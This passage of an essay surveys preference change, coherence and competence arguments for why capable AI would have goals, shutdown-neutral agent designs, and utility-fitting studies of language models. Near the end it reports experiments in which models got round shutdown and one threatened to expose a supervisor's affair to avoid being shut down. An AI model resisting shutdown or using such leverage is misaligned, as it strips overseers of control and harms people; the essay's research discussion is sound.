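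Commitment lets a person enforce her earlier preference, but Strotz did not think this made the earlier preference the right one. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", which makes comparing her interests at different dates as hard as comparing the interests of different people. As a practical matter, he suggested trusting her decisions about periods that start at least a couple of years ahead. She can then weigh 1960 against 1970, both years away when Strotz was writing, without being swayed by an immediate reward.

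### How much people change in ten years

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) tested whether people foresee how much they will change. They recruited most of their more than 19,000 participants through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In one study, 7,519 adults filled in a short personality questionnaire, then filled it in again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared predictions and reports about the same decade of life, for example the change 18-year-olds expected by 28 and the change 28-year-olds reported since 18. A further 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values, such as security and success. Another 7,130 named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and kind of holiday, and said either whether each had been different ten years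 earlier or whether each would be different ten years later.

In all three studies, people predicted less change over the next ten years than people ten years older reported over the past ten. Even the oldest participants showed this gap, though for values and favourites it was smaller than among the young. In a further experiment with 170 people, those asked about their current favourite band said they would pay $129 on average to see it in ten years, while those asked about their favourite band from ten years earlier said they would pay $80 to see it that week.

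One objection is that people may exaggerate how much they have changed. In a commentary titled *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, Jarrett (2013) complained that the study relied on people's memories instead of data on actual change. Quoidbach and his colleagues did make one comparison with such data, using 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about a decade apart. The correlation between the two tests was 0.52. In the French sample, people's current personality correlated 0.51 with the personality they remembered and 0.65 with the one they predicted. A higher correlation means less change, so people appear to have remembered past change accurately but underestimated future change.

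This comparison helps, but it covers only personality, and the Americans took a different test. Some of the difference between two tests taken years apart also comes from people answering inconsistently, so the true correlation is probably higher than 0.52 and closer to what people predicted.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, which the science writer David Berreby describes. Suppose each of a person's five favourites has a 30% chance of changing over the next ten years. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so she is right to answer "the same" five times. Yet there is an 83% chance that at least one will change, and people looking back will report an average of 1.5 changes. Predicted and reported change would therefore differ even if nobody made a mistake.

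The supplement to the study gives this objection some support. Participants originally answered the questions about favourites on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to two categories. On the full scale, the effect was still statistically significant but much smaller (a coefficient of −0.06 instead of −0.19). But 1,163 people also answered a general question about how much they had changed or would change as a person. Ellenberg's argument doesn't apply to that question, and people still predicted less change than older people reported. People probably do underestimate how much they will change, but the study is a poor guide to the size of the error.

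Studies that follow the same people over time avoid relying on memory. In 2016 Anika Josef and colleagues reported on Germans who had rated their own willingness to take risks over up to ten years. People's willingness relative to others was moderately stable, while average willingness fell with age. Michele Vecchione and colleagues, who followed young Italians from the age of about 20 to 28, likewise found that people's relative positions on basic values were fairly stable while the average importance of some values shifted. Stable relative positions don't show that preferences stayed the same, because the positions would also be stable if everyone became more cautious by the same amount.

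### Not knowing what one will want

Some choices change the person who makes them. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and change what they care about. One of her examples is the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say that they love it, but becoming vampires may have changed their preferences, and no human can know what it is like. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. Under decision theory, people should compare how much they would value having a child with how much they would value remaining childless, but she argues that they cannot know beforehand how much they would value having a child.

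One reply is to treat the unknown value like any other uncertainty. If a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that parenthood will be worth 8 to her and a 30% chance that it will be worth 2, its expected utility is 6.2. She could base these probabilities on surveys or on what happened to her friends. Paul objects that a woman who decides this way is relying on other people's experience instead of her own point of view. Paul suggests that people can choose partly to discover what their new life and preferences will be like.

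The reply seems to answer the worry about ignorance, since people often have to act on other people's experience. It does not help with the change in values. Pettigrew, who spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, had seen friends become parents and start to value time with their children above time with friends. Even if he were sure this would happen to him, he would still have to decide which of his values to go by.

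Preferences can also change because a person has few options. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished such adaptive preferences from those that people shape deliberately or form after trying the alternatives. Suppose no university will admit a woman, and she loses interest in studying without noticing why. If universities become willing to admit her and she soon wants to go, her indifference was probably an adaptation. If she remains indifferent, it is harder to tell, because she may have adapted too thoroughly to change back.

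The preference-based account can still describe this woman and predict that she will not apply. But anyone who measures her well-being by whether her preferences are satisfied has a problem, since keeping her out of university appears to leave her no worse off. Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of a change has a similar weakness. Pettigrew discusses a case in which a nudge, such as a well-placed default option, leads someone into an experience that changes her values. She may later approve of the nudge only because it changed her, and the same could be true of people whose wants an AI system has influenced.

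### Weighing earlier and later selves

Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a choice treat herself as a group of earlier and later selves with different values. She would take a weighted average of their utilities for each option and choose the option with the highest average. When outcomes are uncertain, she would use her current probabilities.

Suppose a woman is choosing whether to live for many years in a city flat (A) or a village house (B). She now values A at 10 and B at 4, but she expects that later, wherever she lives, she will value A at 3 and B at 8.

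| Weight on the later self | Average for A | Average for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (only the present self counts) | 10 | 4 | A |
| 50% | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 | A |
| 60% | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 | 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.4 | B |
| 100% (only the later self counts) | 3 | 8 | B |

The choice switches when the later self's weight passes 6/11, or about 55%.

These averages mean something only if a unit of utility stands for the same strength of preference at both times. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so doubling the later self's numbers to 6 and 16 would not change her choices. But with equal weighting, the averages would then be 8 for A and 10 for B, and the woman should buy the house. We can't tell from her choices at either time which pair of numbers to use.

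In this example, adding a constant to all the later utilities would make no difference, because it would raise both averages equally, but it does matter when each option leads to a different later self. Pettigrew's Aneri can become a conservation officer, which she values at 5 and always will, or a police officer, which she values at 3 now but would value at 10 once the job had changed her. She should join the police if her present self gets less than 5/7 of the weight. Adding 10 to all the utilities of her future police self would raise the average for joining the police without changing what any of her selves prefers.

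One way to set a common scale is to assign 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. Pettigrew rejects this because someone who merely imagined a more terrible outcome would then value everything else more highly, including lemon ice cream. He thinks a person can instead compare differences. Aneri might judge that her utility for life as a police officer would rise by as much as it now does when that life includes chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla. Two such comparisons are enough to fix the scale. People may be able to make these judgements after they have changed, but they must choose beforehand, when Paul's doubts about imagining one's future values apply.

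Philosophers also disagree about how much weight to give each self. Giving every self the same weight is simple, but Pettigrew thinks it would make people feel alienated from their own decisions, because they share so little with the selves they will be in fifty years. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) argued that psychological connections between earlier and later selves are a matter of degree, and that old commitments have less force when those connections are weak. One might similarly give less weight to later selves who will share few of one's memories and traits. Arif Ahmed objects that such connections fade quickly at first and then more slowly, so weighting selves this way would lead to the same kind of preference reversals as hyperbolic discounting.

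A person's past values may deserve some weight too. Pettigrew imagines a woman, Blandine, who gave up time with friends to practise music and to study for a job that would support it, and then lost all interest in music. Her studies have won her a place to read physics. He thinks she may reasonably take her earlier values into account, much as someone might honour the wishes of a dead grandmother who had made sacrifices for them.

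Some philosophers try to avoid weights altogether. One option is to follow the preferences a person would like to have, as when a fan of reality television wishes he enjoyed Handel. But those wishes can change too, and Pettigrew sees no reason why they should always take priority.

### Whether the account can allow for change

If a woman prefers a flat to a house now but later prefers the house, describing her preferences takes two rankings, one for each time. The rankings do not contradict each other because they apply at different times. Preference change therefore refutes the assumption that a person has one utility function for life, but it is compatible with the definition of an agent, which does not require preferences to last.

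People whose preferences change can be exploited, and a defender of fixed preferences might reply that this makes changing them irrational. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a friend has spare tickets for two musicals. Someone who prefers *Hamilton* in the morning pays a little to get that ticket instead of a free one for *In the Heights*. In the afternoon she changes her mind and pays again to swap, so she ends up with a ticket she could have had for free. Pettigrew answers that no fixed preference would have served her better in every situation. Preferring *In the Heights* all day would have saved her money here, but if the morning's choice had been final, it would have given her the ticket she actually wanted less that morning. This seems right. She loses money by changing her mind, but that doesn't show that either preference was a mistake. It does give her a reason to wait before paying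 if she can see the change coming.

Assigning preferences to particular times creates a problem, because an observer who can assign new ones at every moment can again fit any behaviour. Prediction therefore requires preferences that last for a while or change in foreseeable ways, as appetite does over a meal or the appeal of £10 does as the day of payment approaches. Human preferences often meet this condition over days and months, but less reliably over decades, and people probably underestimate how much their own will change.

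Dated preferences also leave open which ones should count when they conflict. The account predicts that the woman will choose the flat today and would choose the house in ten years, but someone buying a home for her would still have to decide how much weight to give each preference. If she judges both homes only by her present preferences, she may have a reason to prevent those preferences from changing, a possibility that matters in arguments about power-seeking.

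## Why capable machines are expected to have goals

People plainly want things, even if their preferences have gaps and change, but a machine might not want anything, so anyone who predicts that advanced AI will have goals needs a reason. The coherence argument is that inconsistent preferences lead an agent to make choices that leave it worse off, so a capable machine will not have them. The competence argument is that a machine cannot finish long, difficult tasks without behaving as though it wants something.

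### The coherence argument

Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. It runs as follows:

1. An agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to end up worse off, by its own standards, than it could have been.
2. Highly capable agents will avoid this.
3. Therefore highly capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility.

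Money-pump arguments are the usual support for the first premise. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent that prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It then has an apple again but three pence less, and a dealer who repeated these trades a hundred times would make £3.

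An agent that knows the offers in advance can escape this simple pump, assuming that refusing an offer ends the series. It foresees that once it holds the carrot it will pay to get the apple back, so buying the carrot amounts to giving up the banana for the apple. It prefers the banana, so it stops there, having paid a penny for a fruit it likes better than the one it started with. Philosophers have therefore designed more elaborate series of offers to exploit agents with foresight. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book has the most extensive set. Gustafsson first argues that preferences must be complete, then uses completeness to argue for the other axioms.

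### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between either of them and B, like the woman who could not choose between making violins and nursing, with or without an extra £500 a year. The agent may trade A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with something it likes less than what it started with. Like her, it can avoid this loss by remembering that it gave up A+ and refusing to trade B for A.

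In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley turns this into a general policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. The agent loses nothing by its own standards when it refuses A, because it did not prefer A to B.

Thornley also argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which trades are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the policy did require this. The agent has turned down X and can now choose Y or Z. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent must take Z, which is worse than Y. Because its strict preferences are transitive, Z is also worse than X. But an agent that could foresee that both remaining options were worse than X would have taken X.

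Thornley makes the larger claim that no theorem establishes the first premise, although writers on AI safety had cited "coherence theorems" for about fifteen years. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem link the axioms to expected utility, but neither is about exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments, which show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding bad policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on assumptions about how agents choose, and Thornley's policy violates one of those assumptions.

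One critic in the discussion of Thornley's post called its title plainly wrong, because the theorems exist and bear on coherence. The critic said the same reasoning would let someone deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, because Arrow's theorem has assumptions. Thornley answered that people may call the theorems what they like, but none of them states the first premise, which is correct. The critic also asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences, and Thornley said he was working on one.

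Gustafsson objected to the policy itself, arguing that an agent that holds B and is offered A has no reason to refuse, because what it could have had earlier should no longer matter. Thornley was willing to grant this, because he was asking what advanced machines will do, and a machine might follow the policy even without a reason to. His reply works against a prediction, since the argument fails if capable machines could avoid losses without having complete preferences, but it does not show that they will follow his policy.

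Another commenter suspected that the policy in effect makes the agent's preferences complete, because an agent that has given up A+ for B will from then on act as if it preferred B to A. Thornley agreed that the preferences would eventually become complete, but only after the agent had turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take very long or never happen. Until then, an observer can detect the incompleteness by offering a small improvement, as in the nursing case. If an agent has chosen A over B and later swapped A for B, but will not give up B for A plus a dollar, its preferences are incomplete.

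### Passing up gains

Avoiding losses may not be enough, because an agent with gaps can also miss gains. John Wentworth once thought that incomplete preferences were harmless. Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise, and Wentworth and a co-author, in *Why Not Subagents?*, explain why with an example about choosing a pizza. John and David share one pizza, and either can veto a swap. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

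| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings.

Suppose they agree beforehand to accept both swaps, and the two offers come up equally often. They then get anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. Each replacement of mushroom by pepperoni is worth one unit to both of them. If one offer is more common, they can keep the balance by accepting it only some of the time. Under this agreement the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so its preferences have become complete. Wentworth and his co-author conclude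 that systems with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them.

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the pair loses out only because it judges each offer in isolation. If it knew it could later swap anchovy for pepperoni, it would accept the anchovy without any agreement. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a formal rule of this kind, under which an agent compares whole plans so that it neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains. Wentworth answered that agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley replied that they can assign probabilities to future offers and treat accepting the anchovy as a gamble.

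Part of this disagreement is about who does the optimising. Thornley argues that the agent itself will not see any loss that gives it a reason to change. But developers, or their training process, may favour systems that do better over many trades, and this could fill the gaps in the agent's preferences even if the agent has no wish to fill them. Thornley accepts that training might do this, and that an agent may have no reason to protect its gaps. If it acquires a preference for A over B, it will choose A, which its old preferences also permitted.

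### Incomplete preferences by design

This concession matters to Thornley because he wants to build gaps into machines deliberately. An agent with no preference between a longer and a shorter history has less reason to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a test of this idea by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button makes the game longer. They rewarded the agents for varying the length of the game at random while collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

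Thorstad objects that this makes agents worse at their work. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, which lets it collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, while Cullen's agents press it only about half the time. If the short game had one coin and the long game a hundred, Cullen's agents would collect about fifty on average. They would still get a perfect score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare each game with the best possible result for its length, a measure they acknowledge differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

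The grid-world agents are a first answer to the critic who wanted an example, although they are far from powerful. A designer who wants an agent with incomplete preferences may also have to give up the independence axiom. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if an agent has gaps in its preferences across a rich enough range of outcomes, independence conflicts with another plausible principle. Roughly, that principle forbids preferring one gamble to another unless some prize in the first is preferable to some prize in the second.

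*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes to break the continuity axiom too, by giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over every other task. Such an agent might give up any amount of useful work to make disobedience very slightly less likely, a drawback similar to that of an absolute ban on breaking promises.

### How much pressure there is towards coherence

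Bales rejects the coherence argument for different reasons. He suspects that a money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how machines will behave, but points out that nobody has found one for continuity. The closest is a case in which an agent will pay a penny to avoid any chance of a bad outcome, however small. That may be unwise, but the agent does not suffer a guaranteed loss.

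His objections to the second premise are more interesting because they concern whether avoiding exploitation is worth the trouble. Company boards face fierce competition but still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards have kept majority voting, presumably because few people ever exploit these preferences or because voting has other advantages.

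To exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences, someone would have to know about them and control something the agent wants. They could often use fraud or force instead, which work just as well against an agent with perfectly consistent preferences. Making a machine consistent also takes effort that developers could put into other improvements, such as making it better at spotting fraud. For an agent with a detailed enough picture of the world, maximising expected utility exactly takes more computation than any real system could perform. Bales therefore expects the disadvantages of full consistency to outweigh its benefits.

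Even if the argument succeeded, its conclusion alone would not let us predict behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, as the twitching robot showed. Bales thinks a weaker version of the argument holds, in which developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, and this will push the systems towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a real danger. To make useful predictions, we would also need to specify what kinds of utility function such systems are likely to have. Bales suggests that working out their goals may matter more than the formal model.

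Grace had defended a similar claim in 2021. She thinks incoherence creates a reason for change. An incoherent agent may reform its own preferences, its makers may correct them, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it. She also expects the result to resemble the starting point. Suppose a machine inconsistently trades anything between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. It is more likely to settle on trading twelve than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin or to twitch in some elaborate sequence. An incoherent agent's efforts cancel each other out, like those of a company that keeps rotating between three chief executives with different plans, so becoming coherent tends to make the agent more effective at pursuing what it already cared about.

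Grace does not know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, but it has evidently not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that the argument may not apply to a machine that has nothing like preferences. This seems to be the main limit of the coherence argument, even in its weak form, because the pressure can make a machine's preferences more consistent but does not explain why the machine would have them.

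### The competence argument

The competence argument is a proposed explanation of why capable machines would have goals. In *Learning to Want*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares say that a machine "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. They make no claim about whether the machine has feelings. In a 2023 online essay, Soares borrowed an illustration from Yudkowsky. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, it would make sense to talk about its goals.

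The argument has two premises:

1. Long, difficult tasks in the real world involve obstacles that nobody can fully foresee.
2. A machine that reliably completes such tasks must keep returning to its target whenever something gets in the way.

On Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, it follows that the machine wants the target.

Soares defends the second premise by arguing that a machine can't plan all of its actions in advance. A chess program cannot write down all its moves before the game, because it would need a reply to everything the opponent might do. A plan for a programme of biological experiments would likewise have to cover every possible result, including results that would overturn the theory behind the plan. Whatever carries out the work has to respond to surprises by finding a new route to the same end. Soares regards this as a matter of degree, and calls the connection between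 competence and wanting almost tautological.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow disagrees in Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025). He argues that computers only follow instructions, and that the appearance of goals in an AI system results from its training and is not a sign of independent agency. Readers asked him whether human brains do anything other than compute. His objection also doesn't affect the behavioural definition, because a machine that reliably gets round obstacles is equally hard to stop whether or not it has desires. It does count against moving from this thin sense of "want" to a richer one, such as acting in one's own interest.

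### The precedent of evolution

Soares also argues that a machine may end up wanting something other than what its developers trained it to want, and he cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more surviving descendants, yet the people it produced do not care about that as such. They want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them, all of which went along with reproductive success in the ancestral environment. An observer of early humans might have concluded that they were trying to spread their genes, but the invention of birth control made it clear that they were not.

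Soares expects the same to happen with AI. A machine that learns to do well in training needs some target, but any target that leads to the same behaviour in training will do. He thinks the machine is much more likely to end up with a tangle of things that correlate with the intended goal than with the goal itself.

The main reply is that developers have much more control over a machine than evolution had over people. Evolution selected genes, and genes only influence how a brain learns. People acquire most of their particular wants during their lives, and evolution could not correct a want as it formed. It could only leave some people with fewer descendants. Developers directly adjust the network that produces the behaviour, many thousands of times, and choose the examples it learns from. If a machine starts to do the equivalent of using birth control, they can notice and train it differently.

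This reply weakens the analogy considerably but does not remove the worry behind it. Training still rewards behaviour, so two goals that lead to the same behaviour on every training example earn the same reward. Developers can correct a difference between the goals only if they think of a situation that reveals it. Human evolution is therefore good evidence that selection for one thing can produce agents who want another, but it is a single case and a poor guide to how often this will happen when someone is watching and trying to prevent it.

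### Whether the prompt decides what a machine wants

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that Soares's essay used "want" in too weak a sense. Language models in 2023 could already suggest ways to achieve whatever a user asked for, and find other ways when obstacles came up. If that counts as wanting, people can change what a model wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk require a stronger sense, in which people cannot control or reliably test what the machine wants. Christiano thought the argument relied mostly on moving from the weak sense to the strong one.

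A system that is equally good at answering which action would do most to cure a disease and which would do most to sell shoes may want neither outcome. It may simply be good at predicting the results of actions. Someone could ask it again after each surprise, so nobody would have to write the whole plan in advance, which Soares points out is impossible.

One participant sketched a way to train such a system. A person reviews each hour of its work on a six-month project and rates how promising the actions look. The system learns to take actions that a reviewer would approve of, while the people in charge hold the long-term aim. Companies often work like this, since an employee may help carry out a ten-year plan without caring about it. A system trained this way might perform worse than one trained on final results, though it is unclear how much worse.

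A defender of Soares answered that a machine whose wants come from its prompt still has wants. The defender argued that people should first agree that long tasks require wanting, then ask whether they will be able to see and control what capable machines want. The defender agreed that this ability would be very good news, but doubted that it would last if developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results. The participant who proposed hourly reviews accepted that current systems might lose this advantage if most of their ability came from such training.

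Christiano expected that a system which earns high reward in many different settings would tend to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it, and that this tendency would grow with competence. He did not think the length of the tasks mattered much, and he thought each new language model provided evidence on the question.

His objection seems right about the argument as Soares stated it. A machine can overcome obstacles to a goal without remaining attached to that goal once someone replaces it. The defender is right that this makes control a separate question, but the case for danger then depends on the answer.

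### Knowing how the world works

A theorem from Google DeepMind makes part of the competence argument precise. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that chooses actions to achieve the goals it is given. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every goal, the system's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The theorem shows that anyone who can observe how such a system responds to different goals can work out how its environment behaves.

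Suppose an observer wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. She gives the system a goal it can meet in two ways: the door opens at most k times in 100 presses, or it opens more than k times. The system must choose one with its first action. If the true chance is 30%, a competent system will choose "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 60. The value of k at which its choice switches shows roughly how likely the door is to open.

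If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an event with a 50% chance and a system with a failure rate of 10%, the error in the probability inferred from the system's choices is at most about 0.07 if the system can handle goals of 101 steps, and about 0.007 if it can handle 10,001. A system that is good at long tasks must therefore have learned an accurate model of its environment. A system that pursues only immediate results need not have learned one. Richens and colleagues prove that such a system can perform perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities.

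They also tested the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the trained agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot, and to less general agents.

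The theorem supports the idea that competence at long tasks brings a broad understanding of the world, which a system could use for almost any purpose. But it does not show that the system has a purpose of its own, because in the proof an observer supplies the goals. The system pursues each goal as competently as the last, like the system in Christiano's objection. Richens and colleagues do not assume that the system satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and they note that their result does not show whether the system uses its knowledge of the world to plan.

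### The 2023 forecasts and the agents of late 2026

Soares wrote in his essay that AI was not yet very good at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and did not seem to want much. He took these to be nearly the same fact, so it would be close to a contradiction for one to change without the other. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. When they hit an error, they try something else and return to the task, so they want things in Soares's sense much more than the systems of 2023 did. But Christiano also expected this change, so it does not show which of them was right.

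One participant in the 2023 debate gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. He was 85% confident that, if AI could do this, a system as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. Others replied that nobody knew how to measure whether a system was tool-like. Good novels alone would therefore not have settled the disagreement.

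A better test is whether an agent keeps pursuing a target after someone tells it to stop. Thorstad reports an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that gave shutdown priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

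These results mostly favour Christiano, because a clearer prompt changed what the models did. But a model may still choose harmful means. In another experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Both experiments also used models older than the agents of late 2026. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning than they did in 2023, and both sides of the debate expected this to weaken the control that prompts have over models.

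## What choice tests and error patterns show about language models

Soares and Christiano disagreed about whether a capable machine would have wants that people could not change with a prompt. Researchers have since looked for such wants by giving language models the kinds of choices psychologists give people. These tests can show whether a model ranks states of the world consistently, but finding out whether the ranking affects how the model works requires a different experiment.

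### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 18 open-source language models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs that seemed close in value.

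Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the researchers used a formula that allows for noise. It treats an outcome's utility as varying from one comparison to the next around an average. If μ is the average and σ² the variance, the probability that a model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point z standard deviations above its mean. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1.5 and a gift of $10 has 0.5, and both variances are 0.5. The fraction is then 1 ÷ 1 = 1, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. If the two averages were only 0.1 apart, the figure would be 54%.

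The researchers estimated the averages and variances from some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also had fewer preference cycles. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%.

This is impressively orderly, though many of the triples were probably easy. Almost any sensible ranking puts a fall in poverty above a gift of $10 and an asteroid strike below both, so inconsistent choices among them are unlikely.

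Larger models also came closer to treating gambles as expected utility theory requires. For example, their utility for an even chance of $100 or nothing was closer to the average of their utilities for the two outcomes. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do.

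Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's utilities implied a trade of about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this figure by fitting a curve for each country to the model's utilities for different numbers of lives and comparing the curves, rather than by asking the model for an exchange rate. They note that the same model may deny favouring one country's people if someone asks it outright.

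When models had no clear preference, they often gave the same letter whichever outcome came first. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split, which the researchers interpret as indifference. This averaging made their predictions more accurate. But a model with a gap in its preferences might answer the same way, and telling a gap from indifference would require a small-improvement test.

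### Several rankings in one model

The formula assumes that a model has one ranking and that noise explains any choices that conflict with it. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested a closely related assumption on seven open-weight models. In two tasks, the models judged which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The other two tasks had correct answers and asked which of two American cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and in four wordings.

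Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has one ranking and noise affects every item equally, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, departures from this rule were larger than chance would produce. They remained significant when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

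Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain such choices. That is slightly too strong, because their test assumes equal noise, whereas Mazeika's formula allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with a variance of 4 for A and 0.01 for the others. The model will then choose B over C almost every time but A over C only 69% of the time, which breaks the rule even though there is just one ranking. The choices about the athlete, the executive and the old woman are better evidence against a single ranking. Under Mazeika's formula, the model chooses the outcome with the higher average utility more than half the time whatever the variances, so majority choices can never run in a circle.

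The researchers suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. The combined answers can then form a cycle, as a company board's votes can even when every member is consistent. They fitted up to five weighted rankings to each model's choices and tested them on held-out pairs. Together, the rankings usually predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on questions about half-lives and whom to sacrifice.

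They also calculated an effective number of rankings, in which rankings with small weights count as less than one. For example, three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15% count as about 2.6.

| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
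| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The fitting procedure did not converge properly for four of these entries, so the exact numbers matter less than how they vary. Gemma 4's choices required one ranking for three tasks and about three for jokes. Its choices about whom to sacrifice were still significantly inconsistent, so multiple rankings cannot fully explain the inconsistency.

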